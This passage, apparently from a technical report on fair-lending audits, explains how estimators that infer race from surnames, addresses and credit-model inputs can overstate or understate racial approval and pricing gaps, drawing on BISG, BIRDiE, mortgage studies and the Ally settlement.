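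The requirement about addresses is the hardest to defend for credit. Income and wealth differ between neighbourhoods even among people of the same race, and lenders consider both. Fisher and colleagues cite a simulation by Richard Pace, a fair-lending consultant, that added a fee to loans. Regression estimated the racial difference correctly when the fee depended on race, but its estimate was noticeably wrong when the fee depended on the typical income of the borrower's block group.

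Fisher and colleagues ran their own simulation with five races, five places and five surnames. When their assumptions held, the regression estimator's error shrank towards zero as the sample grew from 100 to 50,000 applicants, while the threshold and weighting estimators converged to wrong values. When they then raised or lowered approval rates in one place, regression was more sensitive than the other methods, and it became the least accurate once the effect of place reached about 30 points.

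That figure should not reassure an auditor much, because the simulated approval rates ranged from 20% to 80% across the races. With racial differences that large, only a large effect of place would distort the regression's estimate. At lender B, where the two halves differ by only 12 points, regression is less accurate than the threshold estimator.

Fisher and colleagues suggest dropping the address and using a proxy based only on surnames. The regression then requires only that approval is unrelated to surname among people of the same race. The estimate is less precise, however, because surnames alone separate Black and white Americans poorly. With the CFPB's correlations of 0.40 for surname alone and 0.70 for surname and address together, an auditor would need roughly three times as many applicants to get the same margin of error.

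### BIRDiE: comparing surnames within a neighbourhood

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), still uses the address but relaxes the assumption about it. Approval rates can differ from place to place, and by race within each place. The method assumes only that surname makes no further difference to approval among people of the same race in the same place. Under this assumption, two Black applicants from the same tract, one named Washington and the other Smith, have the same chance of approval if they also match on any other characteristics the auditor includes.

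For each surname s and place g, this assumption gives an equation:

P(Y = 1 | s, g) = Σ P(Y = 1 | r, g) × p(r | s, g)

The auditor can calculate the left side from the lender's records and gets p(r | s, g) from BISG. The unknowns are the approval rates by race in that place. Because there are many surnames and only a few races, there are usually more than enough equations to solve for these rates.

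Suppose the two halves in the example are two neighbourhoods, and each contains 500 people with one surname and 500 with another.

| Neighbourhood | Surname | Probability of being Black | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Smith | 10% | 67% |
| First | Johnson | 30% | 65% |
| Second | Smith | 70% | 55% |
| Second | Johnson | 90% | 53% |

Within each neighbourhood, a 20-point rise in the probability of being Black goes with a 2-point fall in the approval rate, which implies a 10-point gap between Black and white neighbours. The approval rates are 58% for Black applicants and 68% for white applicants in the first neighbourhood, and 52% and 62% in the second. Most Black applicants live in the second neighbourhood and most white applicants in the first, so the overall rates are 53.2% and 66.8%, a gap of 13.6 points.

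On the same four groups, weighting gives a gap of 7.6 points because it misses part of the difference between neighbours. Regression across both neighbourhoods gives 19 points because it treats the effect of the neighbourhood as an effect of race. If BIRDiE's assumption holds, the within-neighbourhood comparison is right, weighting understates the gap, and regression overstates it.

In practice, a neighbourhood may have only a few applicants, and separate regressions would often give rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE therefore uses a statistical model that keeps every rate within those limits and, in one version, shares information between places. It starts with a guess at the approval rates and uses it to update each applicant's race probabilities based on the lender's decision. It then recalculates the approval rates and repeats both steps until the rates stop changing much. For applicants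 in the 20% half at lender A, this would lower the probability of being Black from 20% to 15% for those approved and raise it to 29% for those rejected. Weighting with these updated probabilities gives the correct approval rates of 50% and 70%.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Weighting estimated this gap at 24.1 points, labelling each person by the most likely group estimated it at 32.5, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5. Party registration suits BIRDiE because Black and white neighbours often differ in politics and surnames probably have little effect of their own. The result is good evidence that BIRDiE works when its assumption is plausible, but weaker evidence that it would work for credit.

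Among a lender's applicants of the same race, outcomes could vary with surname for at least two reasons. An employee might discriminate against certain names, which would violate the assumption directly. Surnames also reflect national origin, and Asian applicants named Nguyen and Gupta may come from communities with different incomes or lengths of credit history. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into narrower ethnic groups and running the analysis again. If the estimate barely changes, national origin is less likely to be distorting it.

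By contrast, the weighting estimator remains correct if a loan officer reacts to names and addresses, provided the officer has no other information related to race. McCartan and colleagues say the same applies to an algorithm if the proxy uses every input the algorithm uses. BISG uses only a surname and an address, so it omits many of the inputs to most credit models.

### Inferred labels inside a regression

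Auditors often want to compare applicants of different races who are similar in other ways, such as age or credit score. To do this, many assign each applicant a race label and include it in a regression with those other factors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied how the results change when some of the labels are wrong.

They show that, in a regression with no other factors, the estimate for each label is an average of the true figures for the groups given that label, weighted by each group's share. At lender A, the people labelled Black are 80% Black, with an approval rate of 50%, and 20% white, with a rate of 70%, so their average is 54%. The people labelled white are 80% white and 20% Black, so their average is 66%. With only two groups, the labelled gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two labels' false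 discovery rates, here 20 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2), or 12 points. In the CFPB's test with an 80% cut-off, the false discovery rates were 11% for the Black label and 3% for the white label, which would shrink a 20-point gap to about 17 points.

Xin and colleagues also prove that wrong labels cannot increase the overall spread between groups if the mistakes balance, meaning that as many white people are labelled Black as Black people are labelled white, and likewise for every other pair of groups. The gap between one pair could still grow, because the result applies only to the spread across all the groups together.

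The balance condition is also hard to meet. In Xin and colleagues' North Carolina data, BIFSG, which adds first names to BISG, labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black. The first number is about 70% larger than the second, though Xin and colleagues call the two comparatively balanced.

The weighted-average result also requires that, among people of the same race, those with wrong labels have the same average outcome as those with correct labels. This condition matters more for an audit. Lender A meets it and lender B does not. It also fails in Xin and colleagues' own data. They gave 1.85 million voters the average car-insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Under the weighted-average result, the difference by inferred race should have been only $1.71, but it was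 $3.42.

Premiums in these data depend heavily on the ZIP code, which the proxy also uses. White people in mostly Black ZIP codes are more likely to be mislabelled, and they also face the premiums charged there. Even after the regression controlled for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated disparity was $2.27 with inferred race, compared with $1.74 with reported race. An auditor therefore cannot assume that mislabelling makes a measured disparity too small, even after controlling for neighbourhood conditions.

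### Bounds when no assumption is safe

An auditor who cannot defend the assumptions behind any of these estimators can report the full range of gaps consistent with the data. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that the data are consistent with more than one gap if the proxy leaves both race and decision uncertain for some applicants, and they give a formula for the exact range.

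The formula rests on simple counting. If p is the Black share of people with the same surname and address, and a is their approval rate, the share who are both Black and approved must lie between two limits:

max(0, p + a − 1) ≤ share Black and approved ≤ min(p, a)

In the 20% half of the example, there are 200 Black applicants, 660 approvals and 340 rejections, so the lender could have approved anywhere from none to all of the Black applicants. In the 80% half, there are 800 Black applicants, 540 approvals and 460 rejections. The lender must have approved at least 340 of these Black applicants, because it rejected only 460 people, and it could have approved at most 540. Altogether, the lender approved between 340 and 740 Black applicants.

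The Black approval rate is therefore between 34% and 74%, and the white rate falls from 86% to 46% as the Black rate rises. The gap could range from 52 points in favour of white applicants to 28 points in favour of Black applicants. So the records alone do not establish which group the lender approves more often.

A better proxy narrows the range considerably. If the two halves had probabilities of 5% and 95%, with the same approval rates, the gap would have to be between 2 and 22 points in favour of white applicants. The range also narrows if the auditor can predict the lender's decisions more closely, so access to the model's inputs could help. Kallus and colleagues also show how to add assumptions and include sampling error in the range.

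Assumptions about direction are easier to defend than the exact conditions behind the estimators. Suppose an auditor assumes that, among people with the same probability of being Black, the lender approves white applicants at least as often as Black ones. By Chen and colleagues' theorem, weighting then cannot overstate the gap, so 7.2 points is a minimum. Suppose the auditor also assumes that, among people of the same race, those with a higher probability of being Black are not approved more often. Any effect of name or neighbourhood then adds to the difference that regression measures, so regression cannot understate the gap and 20 points is a maximum.

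This argument depends on calibrated probabilities, and its assumptions could fail at a lender with a programme to expand credit in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If they hold, the auditor can report an approval-rate gap of 7.2 to 20 points, which rules out equal rates. The adverse impact ratio is between 0.71 and 0.89, so the auditor still cannot tell whether it is below the 0.8 warning line.

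## What happens to measured lending gaps when race is inferred

Researchers who had better race data for comparison have found that inferring race can make a measured lending gap too large or too small. Most of their studies use mortgages, because mortgage lenders record race. The best test on other loans used photographs as the standard for comparison instead.

### Small-business loans on Lendio

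*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024) studied applications made between 2017 and 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards a small business's application to several lenders. Lendio's data do not distinguish a rejection from an offer that the business turned down, so the researchers inferred that the earlier lenders had rejected an application if Lendio later sent it to more lenders. They dropped the cases they could not settle this way, which left 47,504 decisions on 11,190 applicants. Lenders approved about 8% of the applications.

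| Source of race | Black approval rate | Non-Black approval rate | Approval gap | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6.2% | 8.5% | 2.3 points | 0.73 |
| BISG | 7.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 points | 0.84 |

The gap is 43% smaller with BISG. Compared with white applicants only, the gap falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1.4. The two approval-rate ratios, calculated here, are on opposite sides of 0.8, the usual warning line. That matters because federal examiners start with approval rates and, according to Greenwald and colleagues, typically look no further if the rates are similar.

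Neither gap measures discrimination, because the researchers had no information on applicants' credit risk. After adjusting for the lender, the year and the amount requested, they still found different gaps. Black applicants were 1.8 points less likely to be approved when race was identified from photographs and 1.1 points less likely when it was inferred with BISG.

Much of the shortfall comes from how the researchers used BISG. They assigned labels by random draw, so an applicant with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled Black. Over many draws, this produces the same approval rates as the weighting estimator. That estimator understates a gap whenever lenders approve Black applicants less often than others with the same surname and address.

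In the Lendio sample, 38% of the applicants labelled Black were not Black in their photographs, and 11% of those labelled non-Black were Black. If these errors were unrelated to approval among people of the same race, they would shrink an approval gap of 2.3 percentage points to about 1.2. The gap measured with the inferred labels was 1.3 points.

### Reading race from a photograph

To find photographs, the researchers matched applicants to LinkedIn profiles. They accepted a match only if the profile showed that the person already worked at the company that was applying. Software converted each face into a list of numbers describing its features. A model trained on about 170,000 photographs of start-up founders whose race was known then used those numbers to classify the applicant as Black or not. It was right for 91% of the founders held back for testing. Reviewers then checked every photograph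 by hand, using other information in the profile when the image was not enough.

Greenwald and colleagues checked this measure on borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program who had reported their own race. The correlation with reported race was 0.87 for the photographic label and 0.37 for the randomly drawn BISG label. The random draw makes BISG look worse than it is. Suppose 20,000 people each have a 5% probability of being Black, and 1,000 of them are. A random draw labels about 1,000 people as Black, which is the right total, but only about 50 of those labeled will be Black. In the Lendio data, the photographic label had a correlation of 0.48 with the drawn labels and 0.65 with the BISG probabilities.

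Photographs have weaknesses of their own as a standard:

- They show how other people are likely to see someone, which can differ from how that person identifies. For a study of discrimination by a loan officer who meets applicants, appearance may be the more relevant fact. It is less relevant for an online lender that never sees a face.
- Very bright or dim lighting can mislead the software, which also tended to classify South Asian people as Black. The researchers used names to screen out typically South Asian applicants.
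- A Black Hispanic applicant counts as Hispanic in BISG but may look Black in a photograph, so some of the disagreements come from different definitions and are not really errors.
- The method needs a public profile that matches the business. BISG produced an estimate for 139,759 of the firms on Lendio, but the researchers could classify only 11,190 applicants from photographs.

The last limitation makes it hard to estimate the gap among all of Lendio's applicants. People with detailed LinkedIn profiles may be better educated than other business owners, and BISG makes different mistakes for educated applicants.

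### Whom BISG misclassifies

Greenwald and colleagues studied BISG's mistakes among Paycheck Protection Program borrowers who were Black according to either their photograph or BISG. BISG wrongly labelled 44% of these borrowers as Black and failed to identify another 29% as Black.

The borrowers BISG missed tended to live in richer places. A borrower in a ZIP code with twice the income per head of another was about 15 percentage points more likely to be missed. The chance was 27 points lower in ZIP codes with an above-median Black share of the population. BISG uses no income data, but it gives people in whiter areas lower probabilities of being Black, and those areas are richer on average.

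The pattern also held for individuals. Borrowers with a postgraduate degree were 5 percentage points more likely to be Black borrowers whom BISG failed to identify as Black, and 10 points less likely to be borrowers it wrongly labelled as Black. A bachelor's degree made no clear difference.

These errors affect measured lending gaps because education and local income are also related to credit risk. On Lendio, lenders approved 5.6% of applications from Black people whom BISG recognised as Black, 6.7% of those from Black people it missed, and 8.7% of those from people it wrongly labelled as Black. An auditor using BISG therefore overestimates the Black approval rate, because the group counted as Black leaves out some Black applicants with a 6.7% approval rate and includes other people with an 8.7% rate.

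Adding first names brought the measured gap closer to the gap based on photographs, mostly because the people wrongly labelled as Black were now more likely to live in poorer areas and had lower approval rates. An auditor could mistake this for better identification, although the method did not recognise many more Black applicants.

### Whether lenders respond to the measure

Greenwald and colleagues also suggest that lenders may shrink the BISG gap deliberately. In their economic model, a regulator limits the difference in approval rates but can observe only BISG probabilities. A lender can satisfy the regulator by approving more people with high probabilities of being Black, whatever their actual race. Black applicants still benefit on average, because they are more likely to have high probabilities. But among people with the same probability, the lender favors non-Black applicants as strongly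 as before.

In a numerical example based on the Lendio data, an unregulated lender approves 9.0% of non-Black applicants and 4.6% of Black applicants. A regulator then requires equal approval rates as measured by BISG. The measured gap disappears, but the true rates are 8.2% and 7.2%, so about a quarter of the original gap remains.

The Lendio approvals give little support to the explanation that lenders favoured people with high BISG probabilities. If they had, they would have approved Black applicants whom BISG identified as Black more often than those it missed. They approved the identified applicants less often, even after the researchers controlled for local income and education. Non-Black applicants whom BISG labelled Black did not clearly benefit either. Lenders might still have been responding to BISG while differences in credit risk hid the effect, but ordinary misclassification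 is enough to explain the smaller gap.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if regulators stopped using BISG and judged lenders by applicants' actual race, using the photographs as a stand-in. Approvals would shift towards Black applicants, especially those whom BISG misses. They would also shift towards richer, better-educated areas with smaller Black populations, because BISG probabilities are more closely tied to neighbourhood than actual race is. The change would therefore reduce racial inequality but might increase inequality between areas. The simulation gives only the direction of these effects, because nobody observed how the same lenders would behave without regulation.

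### Banks and fintech lenders

The error also differs from lender to lender. Greenwald and colleagues used both photographs and BISG to measure the share of loans that went to Black owners at 369 lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program. At the average lender, the share was 5.3% according to photographs and 8.0% according to BISG, so BISG overstated lending to Black owners.

For fintech lenders, which work online and rely more on automated decisions, the error tended to be in the opposite direction. The photographic share minus the BISG share was 8 percentage points higher at fintechs than at small banks. One possible reason is that fintechs reached more of the well-off Black owners whom BISG misses. Another, consistent with the economic model, is that banks face closer supervision and have more reason to look good on the regulator's measure.

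This comparison covers only businesses that received loans, so it does not show that BISG understates the approval gap more at banks. The Lendio data include rejections, but the difference between fintechs and banks in those data was too uncertain to establish. Only 20 of the lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program data were fintechs. Still, an auditor who ranks lenders by gaps measured with BISG may partly be ranking them by the kind of Black customers they attract.

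### Mortgage approvals by census tract

Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicant's reported race. The public file has no surnames, so they used the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. For example, they assigned every applicant in a tract that was 86% white an 86% probability of being white.

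The threshold estimator overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants at cut-offs of 50%, 80% and 90%. It got the white approval rate about right but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates. The error generally grew with the cut-off. Weighting, by contrast, understated the gaps.

The threshold error came mainly from differences between neighbourhoods. Black applicants in heavily Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, and only the first group could reach the cut-off to be labelled Black. Mislabelled applicants reduced the measured gap by a smaller amount, because lenders approved white applicants more often than Black applicants within the same kind of tract. A 90% cut-off also left 63% of applicants unlabelled, compared with 6.5% at a 50% cut-off.

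This proxy did not use surnames, so it labelled applicants "Black" if they lived in a mostly Black tract. BISG also uses surnames and can identify some Black applicants in mixed areas, so a gap measured with the same cut-off should reflect neighbourhood differences less. The test is good evidence that a cut-off can overstate a gap, but the size of the error does not apply to BISG.

### Prices

Studies of loan prices have more often found that inferring race overstates gaps. Zhang compared ways of using BISG to measure racial differences in mortgage pricing, with reported race as the standard. Assigning each borrower to the most probable group produced a more accurate estimate than the practices then in use. In a literature review, Xin and colleagues cite Zhang's paper and the American Financial Services Association's study as evidence that regressions using BISG tend to overstate disparities.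 They also cite Ioan Voicu's work on mortgages, in which the gap could be understated depending on how the proxy entered the regression.

A simulation by Richard Pace that Fisher and colleagues cite helps explain why measured pricing gaps can be too large. In the simulation, a regression on BISG race probabilities measured the gap correctly when a fee depended on race but incorrectly when it depended on neighbourhood income. If borrowers in poorer areas pay more and those areas have more Black residents, the regression attributes part of the neighbourhood's effect to race and overstates the gap.

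The regression works for intentional discrimination, the only kind the CFPB now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers. But an auditor cannot tell from the regression whether discrimination was intentional, because a large coefficient may come from a fee based on race or from a smaller racial difference produced by neighbourhood pricing.

Xin and colleagues' car-insurance data are an extreme example of neighbourhood pricing. The premiums are quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they vary only with ZIP code, age and sex. As the previous section described, inferred race overstated the difference between Black and white voters' premiums. In the same regression, it understated the differences for Hispanic and Asian voters. Hispanic voters' premiums were $3.55 a month higher than white voters' by reported race and $3.32 higher by inferred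 race. The difference between Asian and white voters was $2.04 by reported race and $1.77 by inferred race.

### Los Angeles mortgages with invented surnames

Fisher and colleagues tested their regression estimator on 54,248 applications for home-purchase mortgages in the Los Angeles area in 2023. The race, census tract and lender's decision were real. The public file has no surnames, so the researchers gave each applicant one at random, weighted by how common each surname is within the applicant's reported race. They repeated this 10,000 times and measured the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates. The ratio calculated from reported race was 0.869.

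Weighting with ordinary BISG had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points. Because weighting made the ratio too high, an auditor would have seen a ratio near 0.97 and might have concluded there was almost no disparity. Regression with adjusted BISG probabilities reduced the error to 2.2 points.

Both the estimator and the racial mix that BISG started from changed between those figures. Fisher and colleagues replaced the mix of all Los Angeles residents with one weighted to match the applicants' incomes, half of which were above $200,000.

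| Group | All residents | Adjusted for income | Actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28.3% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Black | 6.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Hispanic | 45.1% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 16.8% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Other | 3.7% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The income adjustment brought the white and Hispanic shares much closer to the truth but left the Asian share at half its real size. Fisher and colleagues also tried the applicants' actual racial mix, which an auditor would not normally know, and regression was less accurate with it than with the income-adjusted mix. Some of the errors in the best result, which was off by 2.2 points, must therefore have offset each other, and an auditor should not expect the same accuracy in another city.

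The invented surnames also helped the regression because they were unrelated to approval among applicants of the same race, which made half of its main assumption true by design. The addresses were real, so any effect of neighbourhood on approval remained in the data. Regression still beat weighting, thresholds and most-probable-group labels, which suggests that neighbourhood effects within each race were modest in this sample.

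Using surnames without addresses made the estimates less accurate. That comparison is somewhat biased against surnames, because only the surnames changed from one run to the next.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | How inferred race entered | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues | Small-business approvals | Random labels, equivalent to weighting | Too small |
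| Chen and colleagues | Mortgage approvals | Weighting, census tract only | Too small |
| Chen and colleagues | Mortgage approvals | Thresholds, census tract only | Too large |
| Fisher and colleagues | Los Angeles mortgage approvals | Weighting, a 50% threshold or the most probable group | Too small |
| Fisher and colleagues | Los Angeles mortgage approvals | Regression on income-adjusted probabilities | Close |
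| Baines and Courchane | Mortgage interest rates | Probabilities without a cut-off | Too large |
| Xin and colleagues | Car-insurance premiums | Most probable group, in a regression | Too large for Black voters, too small for Hispanic and Asian voters |

The weighting results agree. Weighting underestimated the gap in all three sets of loan approvals, as expected if lenders approve Black applicants less often than white applicants with the same surname and address. This difference in approvals could arise even if lenders don't consider race, because Black and white neighbours can differ in wealth or credit history, and a surname and address reveal little about either.

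Assigning race by threshold overstated the gap in Chen and colleagues' data and understated it in Los Angeles. Differences between the proxies probably explain much of the contrast. Chen and colleagues' proxy used only the tract, so it selected Black applicants from the most segregated areas, where approval rates are low. In Los Angeles, BISG also used surnames, and it started from a population whose Black share was nearly twice that of the actual applicants. Many of the people it labelled Black probably belonged to other groups, whose higher approval rates narrowed the measured gap.

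The table suggests that BISG understates gaps in approvals and overstates gaps in prices, but the price studies also used different estimators, which could explain the difference. It matters more how strongly the outcome depends on where people live, among people of the same race. Insurance premiums depended on this heavily, while the Los Angeles approvals seem to have depended on it less. An auditor who knows how a lender sets prices or makes decisions can predict the direction of the error better than one who knows only BISG's accuracy.

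### The Ally settlement

The largest enforcement case to use inferred race was the 2013 case against Ally over dealers' markups on car loans. According to the consent order, average markups were higher than those for white borrowers by about 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.20 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation to borrowers and an $18 million penalty without admitting the allegations, though Chen and colleagues call the whole $98 million a fine. Similar cases against other car lenders followed between 2014 and 2016.

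Paying compensation meant deciding which borrowers were eligible. Borrowers with very high probabilities of belonging to a minority group were paid unless they opted out, while those with lower probabilities had to confirm that they were eligible. In the CFPB's mortgage test, only 29% of Black applicants had a probability of being Black above 90%, and 8% of the people above that level were not Black. These figures suggest that automatic payment above 90% would miss most Black borrowers and pay some people who are not Black. Asking the rest to confirm their race would reach more eligible borrowers, provided they replied.

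Republicans in Congress attacked both steps. In 2015 the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee published a report calling the CFPB's statistics "junk science". Citing internal documents, the staff argued that officials knew their method could overstate disparities. They also accused the agency of exploiting Ally's need for regulators' approval to keep some of its other businesses. In a second report, in 2016, they objected that the payment process would send money to white borrowers.

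The CFPB argued in its defence that the law kept race out of car-loan files, so it had to use a proxy or leave the market unexamined. The agency also used the probabilities without a cut-off, but this method can still overstate a gap. In Baines and Courchane's mortgage data, it nearly doubled the measured difference in interest rates between Black and white borrowers.

The Ally figures were not necessarily doubled too. A dealer usually meets the customer and sets the markup on top of a rate that already reflects credit risk. A regression would estimate the racial difference about correctly if dealers charged Black customers more because of their race, as in Pace's simulation, but would overstate it if dealers in mostly Black areas charged everyone more. Comparing customers of the same dealer would help separate these two explanations, although many dealers arrange too few loans for a precise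 answer. Neither the agency nor its critics could check the result against reported race, because Ally's loan files did not contain it.

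## Inferring race from the lender's own model inputs

Besides names and addresses, a machine-learning lender may have its applicants' incomes, credit histories, bank transactions and education. Many of these differ on average between racial groups, so an auditor could try to infer race from them. If the lender's decisions depend only on those inputs, this can remove the error that the weighting estimator makes with BISG, but the auditor first needs a sample of applicants whose race is known.

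### Three separate tasks

| Task | What the auditor needs | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run BISG on names and addresses that the lender holds but does not score | Names, addresses, census tables and the lender's decisions | Roughly how much approval rates differ by race |
| Train a classifier to predict race from the model's inputs | The inputs and a sample of applicants with reported race | How much the inputs jointly reveal about race and, with the decisions added, the approval gap |
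| Test which inputs carry race | The inputs, repayment records, and reported or inferred race | Whether a particular input may be standing in for race |

BISG uses only an applicant's surname and address, so it works the same way whether the lender uses a simple scorecard or a machine-learning model. But the machine-learning model may use many facts that BISG leaves out, such as bank balances. If those facts create a racial gap among applicants with the same surname and address, weighting with BISG misses it.

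### Why BISG does not extend to income or cash flow

BISG uses the share of each racial group that lives in a given area, which the census provides. To add bank cash flow to the formula, an auditor would need the share of each group with a given pattern of deposits and withdrawals, and no census table contains that. The Census Bureau publishes household income by race, which Fisher and colleagues used to adjust the racial mix in their Los Angeles study. Population tables also exist for broad levels of education, but not for most of a lender's inputs.

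Even with the right tables, multiplying the probabilities would often give the wrong answer. Suppose BISG gives someone an even chance of being Black or white, and the person's income, cash flow and credit history are each twice as common among Black people as among white people. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% probability of being Black. But if all three reflect the same low income, the second and third add no evidence, and the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

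National figures may not fit a lender's applicants either. According to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a report by the non-profit research centre FinRegLab, almost 30% of Black and Hispanic consumers have too little credit history for the most widely used scores, compared with about 16% of white and Asian consumers. A missing score is therefore some evidence of race in the general population. It could be much weaker evidence at a lender that advertises to students, because its applicants often lack a score whatever their race.

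The CFPB measured BISG's error rates for surnames and addresses, so they do not apply to a classifier that infers race from income and cash flow. The auditor has to measure that classifier's own detection rate, false discovery rate and calibration on applicants whose race is reported and who were not in the training sample.

Outside the mortgage market, such applicants are hard to find. Regulation B lets lenders ask about race for a self-test, but Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, report that very few do. They cite a suggestion that lenders fear the answers would support claims of bias. A government can use race data it already holds, as the Federal Reserve did for a 2007 study of credit scores, which combined a large national sample of credit records with data from the Social Security Administration.

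### How well credit data predict race

The mortgage market offers an early test. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) linked reported race to 9.4 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. Their main question was how machine learning would change predictions of default, so they compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. The inputs included income, credit score, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and state.

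They then used the same inputs to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. In early results presented in September 2020, the AUC was about 0.75 for both methods. The random forest explained 8.1% of the variation in group membership, and the simplest logistic regression explained 6.1%.

BISG's AUC in the CFPB's mortgage test was 0.95 for Black applicants and 0.94 for Hispanic applicants. The two tests used different samples and grouped people differently, and everyone in Fuster and colleagues' data had already received a loan. But the gap in AUC is large enough to suggest that ordinary mortgage data reveal much less about race than a surname and a block group do. Bank transactions, which these mortgage data did not include, could reveal more because they show where people shop and who they send money to.

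Kumar and colleagues cite a more worrying result from the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who trained a model to predict race from the variables in mortgage disclosure data. Together, those variables predicted race better than a ZIP code did. This result is compatible with the AUC of 0.75, because a ZIP code alone is much weaker evidence than a surname and block group combined. A lender can therefore remove ZIP codes from its model and still leave in as much information about race as it took out.

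The published version of the mortgage study (2022) distinguishes two ways a better prediction method can affect racial groups. The method may find more accurate relationships between the inputs and default, or it may "triangulate" race from the other inputs and use it to predict default. To separate the two, Fuster and colleagues measured how much the default predictions improved when they added race as an input. The more flexible of their two logistic regressions explained 2.80% of the variation in default without race and 2.81% with it. The random forest explained 3.23% without race and 3.29% with it. The new method accounted for 88% of the total improvement if it was introduced before race and 98% if it was introduced after, and race accounted for the rest.

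A model can still widen a racial gap without reconstructing race. In Fuster and colleagues' simulated loan market, switching to the random forest raised the share of Black borrowers who could get a loan from 77.7% to 79.3%. But Black borrowers' average interest rate rose from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while white borrowers' rates fell slightly.

### When the race probabilities use every input

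Suppose the lender's model always makes the same decision for the same inputs. Let X be all of an applicant's inputs, and let f(X) be 1 if the model approves the applicant and 0 if it does not. Let p(X) be the true Black share of applicants with those inputs. The weighting estimator then gives the correct approval rate.

1. Applicants with the same inputs all get the same decision, so within that group approval cannot be related to race. The covariance that causes the weighting estimator's error is zero.
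2. The share of those applicants who are both Black and approved is therefore p(X) × f(X).
3. Averaging over all applicants gives the share who are Black and approved. Dividing by the Black share of applicants gives the Black approval rate:

E[p(X) f(X)] / E[p(X)] = P(approved | Black)

When Chen and colleagues proved their theorem, they noted that this case "arises naturally" with machine-learning decisions. They tested it on real mortgage applicants by predicting race from income and simulating approvals that depended only on income and chance. The weighted estimates matched the true approval rates. The randomness did not bias them because it was unrelated to race.

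In the following example, a model uses only income and bank balance, and every applicant is either Black or white.

| Income | Bank balance | Applicants | Black share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 500 | 20% | Approve |
| High | Low | 500 | 40% | Approve |
| Low | High | 500 | 60% | Approve |
| Low | Low | 500 | 80% | Reject |

The lender approves 600 of its 1,000 Black applicants and 900 of its 1,000 white applicants, so the true gap is 30 points. An auditor who knows the Black share in each row, but no individual's race, could get any of these answers:

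| Method | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| Weighting, using income and bank balance | 30 points |
| Weighting, using income only | 20 points |
| Labelling everyone by the more likely group | 50 points |
| Regression on the race probabilities | 150 points |

A proxy based only on income, without the bank balance, underestimates the approval gap by a third. The lender approves 43% of low-income Black applicants and 67% of low-income white applicants, because the white applicants are more likely to have a high balance. Using income alone amounts to assuming that the lender approves both groups at the same rate. BISG has the same weakness at a lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs, because BISG uses almost none of them.

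The regression estimator gives approval rates of 150% for white applicants and 0% for Black applicants. It assumes that, among applicants of the same race, approval is unrelated to the information the proxy uses. Here that information completely determines approval, so the assumption could hold only if the lender approved either everyone or no one in each racial group.

The overstatement can be very large when the inputs predict race poorly. With two groups and calibrated probabilities, regression estimates a gap equal to the true gap divided by the share of variation in race that the inputs explain. In the example, the inputs explain 20%, so regression multiplies the gap by five. If a lender's approvals depended only on Fuster and colleagues' mortgage inputs, which explained 8.1% of the variation, regression would multiply the gap between Black or Hispanic applicants and everyone else by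 about twelve.

Fisher and colleagues reject the weighting estimator for most fair-lending work because a surname and an address do not capture the economic differences between racial groups. This is a good reason not to combine weighting with BISG, but it does not apply to a proxy that includes every economic input to the lender's model.

An auditor can reuse the same probabilities to test other models built from the same inputs. Suppose an alternative model approved only the applicants in the first and last rows. It would approve 500 Black and 500 white applicants, so the gap would be zero. This would be an absurd lending policy, but it shows that a race classifier's accuracy does not determine the gap. The classifier's AUC is 0.75 for both lending models because the inputs and applicants are the same.

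### Where the result stops applying

The proof covers only the model's decisions, which may differ from the lender's final decisions. Suppose the model rejects 500 people, 80% of them Black, and loan officers then approve 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones. The true gap rises from 30 to 32 points. But weighting counts 80 of those 100 approvals as going to Black applicants, so the measured gap falls to 24. Weighting therefore hides the kind of discretion an auditor should worry about. It is safer to use weighting for the model's own output and examine the loan officers' overrides separately.

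The auditor also needs a complete list of inputs. If the lender changed its model halfway through the year, the application date affects the decision and belongs on the list. So does the branch, if branches use different cut-offs.

Calibration is harder to achieve. The auditor needs the Black share among this lender's applicants, and a classifier trained on another lender's customers may estimate it incorrectly. With hundreds of inputs, few applicants will have the same values, so nobody can check p(X) for every combination. But the approval gap depends only on the average probabilities among approved applicants and among rejected applicants, so errors that cancel out within each group do not affect it.

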